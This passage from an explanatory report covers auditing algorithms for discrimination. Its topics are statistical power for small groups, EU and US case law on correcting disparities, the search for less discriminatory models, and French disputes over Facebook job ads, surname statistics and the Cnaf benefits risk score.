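With a selection rate of 60% and 1,000 people in the comparison group, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 25 percentage points for a group of 30 and 9 points for a group of 300. An audit that found "no significant disparity" for a group of 30 young women could easily have missed a gap of 20 points.

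Simulations in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) show the same effect. The test detected a gap of 15 percentage points in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. For example, if a lender refuses half of all applicants, it would refuse all three members of a group by chance one time in eight.

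An auditor can collect more data on such a group or merge it with a similar one, provided the merger does not hide the people at risk. Otherwise, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating the result as unresolved and looking at other evidence, such as the variables the model uses and the firm's documented practice. Some researchers instead give each disparity less weight when the group is small, an approach that Grazioso and colleagues trace to Michael Kearns and others. This weighting makes the statistics more stable but suits a discrimination audit poorly, because small minorities are often the people the law is meant to protect.

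Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% even if the model treats every group alike. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests is held to a 0.25% level. This makes real disparities in small groups even harder to detect. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the disparities reported. A sensible way to decide which groups to investigate first is to rank them by both the size and the significance of their disparity, as the software toolbox *meval* (2025) does.

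### What EU law says about combined grounds

Under Parris (2016), a young woman in the table above would struggle to claim indirect discrimination based on sex and age together. In that case, Trinity College Dublin's pension scheme covered a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. David Parris had been with his partner for about 30 years, but the law had not let them do either before he reached that age. Advocate General Kokott wrote that the judgment would "reflect real life" only if it analysed the combination of age and sexual orientation (EU Law Analysis, 2016). The Court declined to combine them, so a claimant must show discrimination on at least one ground alone.

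Claimants may be able to get around Parris. If the lender has a separate product or model for customers under 25, the contested practice applies only to them. Under the reasoning in Allonby, the pool would then be people under 25, and a simple comparison by sex would show acceptance rates of 40% and 80%. Direct sex discrimination also does not require the firm to have treated all women badly. Wachter and colleagues note that in Roca Álvarez (2010) the Court found unlawful discrimination against a subgroup of men.

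Legislation has also begun to address intersectional discrimination, which is discrimination on a combination of grounds. Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, notes that the 2023 Pay Transparency Directive expressly includes it. The directive concerns pay, so it does not directly help a loan applicant, but an auditor of a pay system should treat checking combined groups as a legal requirement.

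### Decisions with more than two outcomes

Most fairness measures assume a yes-or-no decision, but a lender might accept some applicants at its standard rate, accept others at a higher rate and refuse the rest. Suppose the shares are 80%, 10% and 10% for men and 50%, 40% and 10% for women. An auditor who compares only acceptances and refusals will find 90% accepted in both groups, but the impact ratio for acceptance at the standard rate is 0.625 (50% divided by 80%).

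In November 2026, Grazioso and colleagues measured how much such simplification distorts results. They used a dataset of students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated, and a version of the Adult data with three classes based on income and education. They trained random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict the three outcomes, and recorded the largest gap between any two groups for any outcome. They then merged two of the three outcomes into one, either only when measuring fairness or before training a new model.

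The simplified measures usually understated the disparity, by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Adult data, the largest gap in selection rates between men and women was 0.32. When the auditor compared only the low-income, low-education class with everyone else, the gap fell to 0.05, or to 0.02 with a newly trained model.

Overstatement was less common and reached 0.16. It occurred among the students when the researchers trained a model to separate those still enrolled, about 18% of the total, from the rest. They explain that the model favoured the larger category, which inflated the difference in accuracy between groups.

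Part of the understatement follows from the definition, because the full measure is the largest gap across all outcomes and the gap for a single outcome is often smaller. In the Adult data, an auditor who kept the original model and checked each of the three outcomes would have found gaps of 0.05, 0.32 and 0.27. The largest, 0.32, equals the full measure, so the serious mistake is to check only one outcome.

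The same applies to protected grounds with several values. If a lender accepts 40% of applicants under 30, 70% of those aged 30 to 60 and 40% of those over 60, comparing applicants under 45 with those over 45 could show no gap.

Grazioso and colleagues add that a provider could formally satisfy the AI Act's duty to examine bias with a two-outcome test, because the Act does not specify which outcomes to distinguish. A court would look at the actual decision, so an audit that ignored the higher interest rate would be little help to the lender.

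### What an auditor can defend without a legal number

Chhun and colleagues say that no universal threshold makes a fairness measure acceptable or unacceptable. They advise firms to look at the size of the gap, its statistical reliability and its practical effects, and to check whether the conclusion changes with different groups or thresholds. Each measure should come with a confidence interval and the method used to calculate it.

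Firms that train their own models should also repeat the training with different random starting points, since two runs on the same data can produce different disparities. That variation does not excuse a disparity in the model a firm uses, because the model's decisions still affect people. If another run produces an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, the firm will find it harder to argue that the model it chose was necessary.

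The advice is sound, but it leaves a firm to decide when to act. European case law gives a rough idea of how large a disparity must be. Wachter and colleagues collect the few cases with explicit figures, which mostly state what share of the disadvantaged people were women. The Court accepted 80% in Moreno and 87% in Gerster, while the Advocate General in Nolte thought 60% would probably be "quite insufficient". If a rule applies to equal numbers of women and men, these shares mean women are disadvantaged 4, 6.7 and 1.5 times as often as men. The ratio in Seymour-Smith was 1.4, and the Court doubted that it was enough.

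The loan model's refusal ratio of 1.9 falls between the doubtful cases and the clear ones. An auditor could reasonably describe it as a substantial disparity that the bank should be ready to justify. These cases do not support a pass mark of 1.5 or 4, because there are few of them, they all concern sex, and the Court has said that a smaller disparity may count if it persists.

Persistence also affects how an auditor should combine results over time. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications each from women and men every quarter and accepts 67% of the women and 70% of the men. The gap in any one quarter is about one standard error, so an auditor who tests each quarter separately could find nothing significant in twelve quarters. When the data are pooled over those three years, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors.

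A firm can still set its own threshold for investigating gaps, and should base it on the effect on people. For example, a lender that receives 50,000 applications a year from women might decide to investigate any gap of one percentage point or more, because one point represents 500 women. Before running the test, it should fix the threshold and say what it will do if the result is inconclusive. If the gap reaches the threshold, the lender should look for the cause and for a less harmful alternative. It should keep the figures even for a smaller gap, because a court may think that gap needs justifying.

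## Correcting a disparity without creating a new discrimination

A firm that cannot justify a disparity has to reduce it, but discrimination law also protects the people who would lose from the correction. For example, equalizing selection rates may require the firm to treat two people with the same risk differently. The choice of fairness measure therefore depends partly on what the firm may lawfully do to satisfy it.

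### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Chhun and colleagues distinguish corrections by the stage at which they intervene. A developer can change the data before training, for example by giving some records more weight, relabelling doubtful outcomes, or transforming variables so that they reveal less about group membership. During training, the developer can add a penalty, so that the model minimises

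prediction error + k × disparity

where a larger k gives more weight to fairness. After training, the firm can leave the model alone and adjust its scores or cut-offs. This is often the only option for a firm that bought its model and cannot retrain it.

The cause of the disparity helps to decide which correction to use. If a model widens an existing gap in repayment, Chhun and colleagues suggest changing the training or the decisions. If it only reproduces the gap, they suggest starting with the data. They also warn that a correction for sex can worsen results by age, so the auditor has to repeat the tests on every protected ground afterwards.

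### Separate cut-offs for the 200 applicants

Suppose the bank has a score that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and that the estimates are right on average in both groups.

| Estimated chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 10 |
| 70% | 30 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 0 | 40 |

As before, 80 people in A and 50 in B would repay. The bank now accepts everyone with a score of at least 70%. To reach demographic parity with the same number of loans, it could raise the cut-off for A to 90% and lower it for B to 50%.

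| Cut-off | Accepted, A / B | Impact ratio | Loans repaid | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 90 / 30 | 0.33 | 98 | 22 |
| 90% for A, 50% for B | 60 / 60 | 1.00 | 92 | 28 |
| 50% for everyone | 100 / 60 | 0.60 | 118 | 42 |

With separate cut-offs, the bank refuses 30 people in A who have a 70% chance of repaying and accepts 30 in B who have a 50% chance. Each of those 30 people in A could truthfully say that the bank would have lent to them if they had belonged to B. Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids that complaint and raises the impact ratio to 0.60, but the bank has to accept 20 more defaults.

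Other measures can require separate cut-offs too. Chhun and colleagues note that equal error rates generally require them when risk differs between groups. Predictive parity can even require a higher cut-off for the disadvantaged group. With the 70% cut-off, 83% of accepted applicants repay in A and 77% in B, so the bank could close the gap by requiring higher scores from applicants in B.

### What US law forbids

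The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using "different cutoff scores" or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for an employer trying to reduce a disparate impact. It probably covers a hiring model's score, although the Act does not define "employment related tests". The ban does not apply to lenders, but a lender that set cut-offs by race or sex would risk a disparate-treatment claim.

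The Supreme Court limited another kind of correction in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven had held promotion exams for its firefighters. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted then sued the city.

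The Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment. To discard the results because of race, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it used them. The low ratio was not enough, because the city might still have shown that the exams were job-related, and it lacked strong evidence that it had refused an equally valid alternative. An employer that wants to withdraw a hiring model after seeing who it selected should therefore first gather evidence on both points.

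The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. A developer who compares several models before scoring any applicant is therefore in a stronger position than New Haven was.

In its 2026 opinion on Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because some group then loses on account of race. On this view, an employer could break the law by choosing a model because it narrows a racial gap, even if the model never receives anyone's race.

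This argument is hard to reconcile with the statute. Under the third step of the disparate-impact test, an employer is liable if it refuses an equally effective practice with a smaller impact, so it can hardly also be at fault for adopting one. Identifying such a practice requires comparing its effects on groups. The office itself keeps this step and treats such a refusal as a sign of hidden intent.

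Another reply is that if two models are equally accurate, no applicant has earned a decision from the one the developer happened to train first. This reply is weaker if the firm gives up accuracy to reach a fixed racial target, which looks more like a quota. The office points out that the Court left the constitutional question open in Ricci, so a US employer should record both the business reasons for its choice of model and the reduction in disparity.

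### Automatic preference and tie-breaks in the EU

In European law, corrections that favour a disadvantaged group fall under positive action. The equality directives allow member states to adopt such measures but do not generally require them. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that some national laws leave out private firms, so a bank must first check whether its country lets it take positive action.

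The leading cases all concern the promotion of women at work.

| Case | Rule | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Kalanke (1995) | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the post where women are under-represented | Unlawful |
| Marschall (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to an individual man tilt the balance | Lawful |
| Badeck (2000) | Targets for women in some academic posts, based on their share of graduates, with individual assessment | Lawful |
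| Abrahamsson (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the post ahead of a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

The bank's separate cut-offs would fail under these principles because they operate automatically and place an applicant with a score of 50% ahead of one with 70%, much as the university in Abrahamsson preferred a less qualified candidate. *The Neutrality Fallacy* finds that any correction that forces equal selection or error rates despite different base rates amounts to a hidden quota, whatever technique the developer uses.

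A tie-break is easier to defend. Weerts and colleagues suggest treating candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and then preferring those from the under-represented group. A person must still be able to reverse that preference for reasons specific to a candidate. But Weerts and colleagues doubt that judges could easily tell whether scores of 0.90 and 0.92 represent equal qualifications.

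Tie-breaks also achieve much less than separate cut-offs. Suppose the bank can make only 100 loans. It accepts the 70 applicants with scores of 90% and has 30 loans left for the 50 applicants with scores of 70%. A lottery would on average give 18 of these loans to A and 12 to B, for an overall impact ratio of 0.28. If the bank instead prefers B in every tie, B gets 20 and A gets 10, and the ratio rises only to 0.43.

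*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) infers from Badeck and Marschall that firms can justify changes to the data or training more easily than a later re-ranking of candidates. It also proposes an "attenuated Marschall standard", which would allow a correction at any stage as long as people scrutinise it meaningfully, even if they do not review every re-ranked candidate. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) is stricter about re-ranking and considers human review of these decisions necessary. This stricter reading is closer to Marschall, where the employer had to assess each candidate's situation.

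The Court has also limited corrections that make the favoured group worse off. In their earlier paper, Weerts and colleagues cite Milkova and Cresco, in which the Court held that people in the disadvantaged group must receive the same advantages as the favoured group. In Cresco, an employer could not simply withdraw a holiday benefit that the law had reserved for workers of certain religions. The obligation lasts until new measures restore equal treatment, so it may not stop a bank from adopting a stricter cut-off for all future applicants. But it makes a correction that refuses 30 more people in A harder to defend than one that only accepts more people in B.

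### When a correction is not a preference

Treating every correction as positive action assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral. *The Neutrality Fallacy*, by Weerts and colleagues, argues that it often was not. For example, a model trained on hiring decisions that underrated women is not neutral. Training it instead on a better measure of job performance removes an error without giving women an undue advantage.

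The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view in 2023. The dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act. The ruling is helpful to firms, but it comes from a national equality body, and a dating app has no outcome comparable to a borrower's default to weigh against equal treatment.

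It is difficult to know how much of a gap is error. Records alone cannot show whether fewer women succeeded in a job or whether managers rated them unfairly. A developer who simply equalises selection rates may go beyond correcting the error and give a preference. The audit file should therefore contain separate evidence of the error, such as a comparison of managers' ratings with sales or output.

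The stage at which the firm uses the protected ground also matters. According to *The Neutrality Fallacy*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that using it in training but not in decisions may be lawful, because this removes bias from a process that would otherwise be unfair. A developer might give extra weight to records from a small group for which the model predicts poorly. This can improve predictions for the group without harming anyone else, although it can also distort the scores if the groups' base rates differ.

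| Correction | Uses the person's group at the decision? | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a biased outcome or collect better data | No | Lowest risk | Best seen as avoiding discrimination |
| Reweight records or penalise disparity in training | No | Defensible, but contested if the aim is racial balance | Easier to justify than re-ranking, unless it works as a hidden quota |
| Choose the fairer of two equally useful models | No | Fits the alternative-practice step | Fits the necessity test |
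| Give the model the protected ground as an input | Yes | Likely disparate-treatment claim | Likely direct discrimination if someone is worse off |
| Set separate cut-offs | Yes | Banned for employment tests | Probably unlawful automatic preference |
| Break ties in favour of one group | Yes | Risk of disparate treatment | Possible with individual review, where national law allows it |

A correction may still be unlawful in Europe even if the final decision does not use the protected ground. A training penalty can lead a model to give favourable weight to proxies for group B, and under CHEZ a court looks at the reason for using a neutral criterion. Correcting at the decision stage also has a practical drawback, because the bank would need to know every new applicant's group, while Article 4a of the AI Act requires it to delete special category data once it has corrected the bias. This deletion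 requirement suits a one-off correction during development much better than permanent cut-offs that differ by ethnic origin.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Both legal systems favour replacing a model with one that serves the firm equally well and has a smaller disparity. Such models often exist because training is partly random, so two runs can be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes.

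*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that US firms must make reasonable efforts to look for less discriminatory alternatives. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports a stronger argument by Emily Black and colleagues that a firm can hardly call a particular model a business necessity when other models predict just as well. Under Title VII, however, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

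In 2020, the US federal housing department said firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, but in 2023 it said that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). Neither statement specifies how much a firm must spend searching for alternatives.

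In the EU, the firm has to prove that its model is necessary. A firm that never searched for less discriminatory models will struggle to show that none would have served its aim. The court also weighs the harm against the benefit, so the firm should keep its results for models that are slightly less accurate but have much smaller gaps between groups. A US court might disregard those models because they are not equally effective.

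Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) proved in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only for models that are already very accurate. In the loan example, someone who knew the future could accept 50 good borrowers from each group. All 100 would repay, which is better than the bank's 98 repayments and 22 defaults, and there would be no gap. The bank cannot see the future, so this proves only that improvement is mathematically possible, not that anyone can train a model that achieves it.

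They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that someone with full information about the population can feasibly find one very close to it. A firm can therefore reasonably refuse to search for the least discriminatory model, but this hardly justifies refusing to search for a less discriminatory one.

In an experiment on the Adult income data, Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest up to 100 times on random samples and chose the version with the smallest disparity on separate evaluation data. As they trained more models, the chosen model's average disparity on fresh data fell without making the model less useful to the firm. But they also became less likely to have picked the best model. An auditor should therefore report the chosen model's disparity on data not used to choose it.

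A claimant can also exploit chance. Laufer and colleagues show that one can almost always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. Such a rule could memorise who repaid in the old records and accept everyone in the new ones, which would be useless to a lender. They conclude that a court should judge a proposed model by its reasonably expected performance on future applicants. They would judge a firm's past conduct on the data it had before launch, because later data may reveal a difference between models that nobody could have seen at the time.

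### How much searching is enough

Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when a firm can stop training more models. The firm sets in advance the cost of training another model and the value of reducing the disparity, and it stops once the expected gain from one more model is worth less than the cost. If a model costs €200 to train and the firm values a reduction of one percentage point at €20,000, it should continue until the expected gain falls below 0.01 points. Their method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that gain. The limit holds with high probability, so the firm can show it to a court.

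On public credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. A bank with an ordinary credit-scoring model therefore has a weak argument that training this many models costs too much. But the result covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. A firm could train 60 models on the same flawed variables and miss the improvement that payment records would have brought. The firm also decides how much a smaller disparity is worth, and a judge may value it more highly.

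Claimants have a harder task because they rarely have the firm's data or computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik et al., 2025) proposes a way to show that a better model exists without building it. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, plots the best combinations of accuracy and demographic parity they achieve, and uses a formula to estimate the best combinations a model as large as the firm's could achieve. If the firm's model falls far short of that estimate, a fairer one probably exists.

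The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the firm used to train it. The firm would have to supply most of this, but it could keep the model secret. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data. The formula covers demographic parity but not equal error rates or predictive parity.

In a US case, the estimate may not be enough even if it is accurate, because the claimant has to show that the employer refused to adopt an alternative, and an employer cannot adopt a point on a curve. The estimate could be more useful in Europe, where a claimant could cite it to challenge the firm's evidence that its model was necessary.

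## Proving discrimination by an algorithm before French and European bodies

Claimants usually start with what an outsider can observe, such as who saw a job advertisement or whose names appear in a staff register, rather than with a firm's model or data. This evidence is often rough, but in civil cases it only has to support a presumption of discrimination, which the respondent must then rebut.

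### Facebook's job advertisements

Global Witness, a campaign group based in England, tested how Facebook distributes job advertisements in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. It did not ask Facebook to favour either sex, so Facebook's own system determined who saw each advertisement. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. The findings, published in 2023, led to four complaints by French and Dutch women's rights groups.

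Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Global Witness, the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, complained to the Défenseur des droits, France's equality body. On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des droits found that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Kumararajah, in *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*, writes that men made up almost the entire audience for the ads for mechanic jobs, and that Meta had three months to set out corrective measures.

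The wording of the finding leaves open whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. In the translation quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which sounds more like direct discrimination. To prove direct discrimination, a claimant would want to know whether the system used each person's sex, or something inseparable from it, to choose the audience. Indirect discrimination is easier to show without access to the system, because the unequal audience is evidence of a disadvantage.

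The decision is not binding. The Défenseur des droits can recommend changes, publish its findings and submit observations to a court, but it cannot fine Meta or award damages. Meta rejected the decision on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Anyone who wants compensation or an enforceable order has to go to court, where the decision would be evidence that a judge could accept or reject.

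The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had reached the same conclusion on 18 February 2025. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights group, had requested the opinion with Global Witness, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The institute found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). Meta had failed to show that its system did not discriminate. The institute's opinions are not binding either.

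Both bodies thus relied on unequal audiences for the same kinds of job, and both classified the result as indirect discrimination. In effect, they applied demographic parity to the chance of seeing an advertisement:

P(shown the advertisement | woman) = P(shown the advertisement | man)

Neither decision, as reported, set a numerical threshold or limited the comparison to people qualified for the job. Global Witness could hardly have limited its comparison that way, because an advertiser can see the sex of the people in its audience but not their diplomas.

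The sex of the audience is not quite enough to calculate an impact ratio, because women and men may not use Facebook in equal numbers. If w is the share of women among those who saw the advertisement and u their share among the users who could have seen it, then

impact ratio = w(1 − u) / (u(1 − w))

Suppose 10% of the audience for a mechanic's job are women. The ratio is 0.11 if half of the eligible users are women and 0.17 if 40% are. The disparity is very large in both cases, so not knowing the share of women among eligible users matters little. It matters more for an audience that is 45% women, where the ratio is 0.82 if half of the eligible users are women and 1.23 if 40% are.

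Adding up views across all the advertisements would hide the disparity. If 900 men and 100 women see the mechanic's job, and 100 men and 900 women see the teaching job, each sex accounts for 1,000 views. An audit of the total would find parity, although most women never learned of the mechanic's job. An auditor of a distribution system therefore has to report results for each type of job.

Meta could argue that its system shows people the ads they are likely to click on. The system might predict clicks equally well for both sexes and so satisfy predictive parity. But that accuracy would matter only to justification, where Meta would have to explain why past clicking habits should determine who hears about a job.

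### Surnames in a staff register

French courts have accepted statistics about much smaller groups. A temporary worker completed assignments as a fitter and pre-assembly worker at Staubli Faverges, an industrial company, between 2015 and 2019. The company did not hire him permanently, and he sued for discrimination in recruitment. The company had to disclose its staff register, which he used with its organisation chart to sort employees by whether their surnames sounded European.

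The ruling of the Cour de cassation (2022) of 14 December 2022, in case 21-19.628, gives his results:

| | European surnames | Non-European surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary workers who received a permanent contract | 18.07% | 6.9% |
| Employees who had a permanent contract | 80.93% | 21.43% |

People with non-European surnames also made up 8.17% of temporary workers but only 2.12% of permanent employees in the same posts. The appeal court in Chambéry held that these figures together suggested discrimination. The Cour de cassation upheld its judgment.

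The employer had objected that the figures ignored the number of applications, the candidates' qualifications and the nature of the jobs. These are reasonable objections to treating the figures as proof of discrimination, but the appeal court used the figures only to raise a presumption of it. To rebut it, the employer offered four examples from a list of 22 workers with non-European surnames. The appeal court found this insufficient, and the Cour de cassation left that assessment to the appeal court.

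The company also argued that it could not respond with its own analysis because the law forbids employers to compile statistics on employees' origins. The French limits on ethnic data do make such an analysis difficult. But the employer could have explained its decision on each of the 22 workers by citing their skills, the posts available and the dates, without classifying anyone by origin.

The employer's remaining defence was that it had preferred younger candidates who were new to the labour market and whom it could train. The appeal court did not accept this as an objective reason unrelated to origin. An employer relying on such a preference would also have to justify treating candidates differently by age.

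The statistical evidence was uneven. The impact ratio for permanent contracts is 0.38, but the group was small. If each of 22 workers had an 18.07% chance of a permanent contract, two or fewer would get one about a fifth of the time. Chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 81% and 21%, but that comparison counts everyone on the staff, including people hired years earlier from a different pool of applicants. The judges considered the figures as a whole and did not require a significance test or a minimum ratio.

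This unpublished ruling concerned one set of facts, so it does not establish that surname statistics will always be enough. But it fits the usual French approach to proof, which the Défenseur des droits (2022) describes as a set of converging indications, without requiring direct proof of fault. The claimant only has to create a reasonable doubt in the judge's mind.

French labour courts also accept a more controlled comparison, the Clerc method, named after the Peugeot trade unionist who developed it. The claimant compares their pay over the years with that of colleagues who joined at about the same time with similar qualifications. This method is close to conditional demographic parity, whereas the surname figures compared selection rates with little adjustment. French judges have accepted both kinds of comparison, depending on what evidence the claimant could obtain and how the employer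 responded.

### The family benefits agency's risk score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), which runs France's family benefits, gives each recipient household a risk score and uses it to choose whom to check. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the agency's refusal to withdraw the system.

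On 15 January 2026 the agency published the code of a new version. It has one model for months in which the agency used automatically reported income data and another for months in which it did not, and it combines their scores. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief filed two weeks later, lists the variables that the claimants consider discriminatory. It gives an odds ratio for each. The table shows a selection, including a higher income, which lowers the score:

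| Variable | Odds ratio without reported income data | Odds ratio with reported income data |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits averaging more than €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Activity bonus, a top-up for low earners, above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in minimum-income entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

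If a household's estimated risk is p, its odds are p/(1 − p). A variable's odds ratio is the number that multiplies these odds when the variable applies and everything else stays the same. For example, a household with an estimated risk of 5% has odds of 0.053. An odds ratio of 2.7 raises these to 0.142, which corresponds to a risk of 12.4%.

The claimants argue that any ratio above 1 attached to family situation or economic vulnerability, both protected grounds in France, is direct discrimination. The agency replies that it needs this information to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that calculating a benefit is different from deciding whom to investigate. They are right that being lawful to use for one purpose does not make the information lawful to use for the other.

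The ratios resemble the results of a paired test, since each one isolates the effect of a single variable. They do not show whether the households are in a comparable situation. A household that receives no activity bonus cannot receive too much of it, so the agency can reasonably argue that recipients and non-recipients are not comparable. It would need a different argument for a spouse's lack of work.

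The indirect discrimination claim rests on the agency's own statistics. In October 2025 its research department compared the households with the top 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024. Single-parent households, including those headed by single mothers, were over-represented in the top 5%, as were people on low incomes and households that included a non-EU national. The study found this under both the new model and the one used since 2018.

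According to the brief, the agency called its study neither reliable nor significant. The study covered every recipient, however, so it had no sampling error in the ordinary sense. A better objection is that the agency does not check everyone in the top 5%. In 2021 the score triggered 254,158 checks, covering about 1.9% of households. The claimants reply that these checks are concentrated among the highest scores, and the minutes of the agency's ethics committee record that staff check almost every file in the top 1%.

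Figures for single-parent families allow a comparison between the score and actual overpayments. These families make up 16% of recipients and 36% of checks, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. They account for 49% of the top 1% of scores under the 2018 model and 27% of long-lasting, large overpayments, according to the ethics committee's minutes published by Cnaf (2025).

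| | Share who are single-parent families | Their rate divided by other households' rate |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 16% | 1.0 |
| Long-lasting, large overpayments | 27% | 1.9 |
| Checks | 36% | 3.0 |
| Top 1% of scores | 49% | 5.0 |

If the figures cover comparable populations and periods, single-parent families had such overpayments about twice as often as others but reached the top 1% of scores five times as often. The difference in overpayments therefore does not fully account for the difference in scores. Even an accurate score can show a larger gap between groups in its top 1% than in their average risk, so these figures do not prove that the model overestimates single parents' risk, but they are a reason to ask the agency for an explanation.

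In a passage the claimants quote, the agency says the targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones. It adds that choosing files at random, or by the largest payments, would burden some groups differently. That is true, but a court assessing necessity would need to know how much each method recovers and whom it burdens. The ethics committee discussed the same point and, according to its minutes, noted that the Council of Europe has urged states since 2017 to abandon such targeting, which means choosing files at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously.

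The agency's published results do not include that comparison. Cnaf reports 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. The score triggered fewer than 300,000 checks in 2021, so most of the checks in these totals must be of other kinds. Better evidence would be the overpayments found per 1,000 checks in each group, both for checks triggered by the score and for a random sample. For example, if checks found large overpayments in 30% of the selected single-parent households and 50% of the other selected households, the agency might be investigating single parents on weaker grounds.

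The claimants also argue that the score is an automated decision under the GDPR. They cite the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as a decision because lenders relied on it heavily. The agency says its inspectors do not see the scores, but it acknowledges that their lists are sorted by score.

The Défenseur des droits has submitted observations supporting the claimants, and ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026, as the exchange of written arguments was ending. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) asks the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice. The claimants expected a hearing in the spring. Until there is a ruling, the brief is only one side's argument, so anyone citing the dispute would need to check for a later decision in case 498440.

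### Who can sue, and how claimants obtain data

A victim of discrimination can sue in the civil or labour courts, or complain to the Défenseur des droits free of charge. In employment cases, a representative trade union can sue on an employee's behalf if the employee has been told and does not object. An anti-discrimination association can do so if it has existed for at least five years and has the employee's written agreement. Organisations can also challenge a public body's rule before the administrative courts without naming a victim, as in the benefits case.

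Group actions let an organisation sue on behalf of several people harmed by the same breach. A law of 30 April 2025 replaced France's separate schemes, including the one for discrimination, with a common procedure. Approved associations can use it to seek compensation and an end to the breach, and representative unions can bring actions over discrimination at work.

An algorithm suits this procedure because it applies the same rule to everyone, but the group figures do not identify who would have received a better decision. In the loan example, the equal-error-rate model accepts 76 of 100 people in group A and 55 of 100 in B. If a court decided that B should have had A's selection rate, 21 of the 45 people refused in B would have received loans, but nobody could say which 21. French law can compensate a lost chance, so one approach would be to treat each of the 45 as having lost a 47% chance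 of a loan. An auditor could refine that estimate with individual scores if the scores were reliable.

Claimants obtain evidence from private firms mainly through the courts. Under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can order disclosure before a trial if the applicant has a legitimate reason to secure the evidence. On 8 March 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld an order to disclose the payslips of eight male colleagues, with unnecessary personal details removed, to a woman who suspected unequal pay. A rejected borrower could seek acceptance rates by sex in the same way, but would need to explain why the data were necessary and keep the request proportionate.

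The GDPR gives people access to their own data and, for automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit score, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh the competing interests. A person can use this right of access to learn why a system refused them, but not how it treated other people.

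Public bodies are easier to investigate because French law gives everyone a right to administrative documents, and an advisory commission, the CADA, considers refusals. Even so, La Quadrature du Net had to seek the documents in stages. The CADA gave its opinion in December 2022, and the agency released parts of older versions of its code in March 2023. The claimants obtained the internal study because some of them sat on the agency's ethics committee. On 28 January 2026, they were still requesting the 2018 model, which was in use when the agency made the decision they were challenging.

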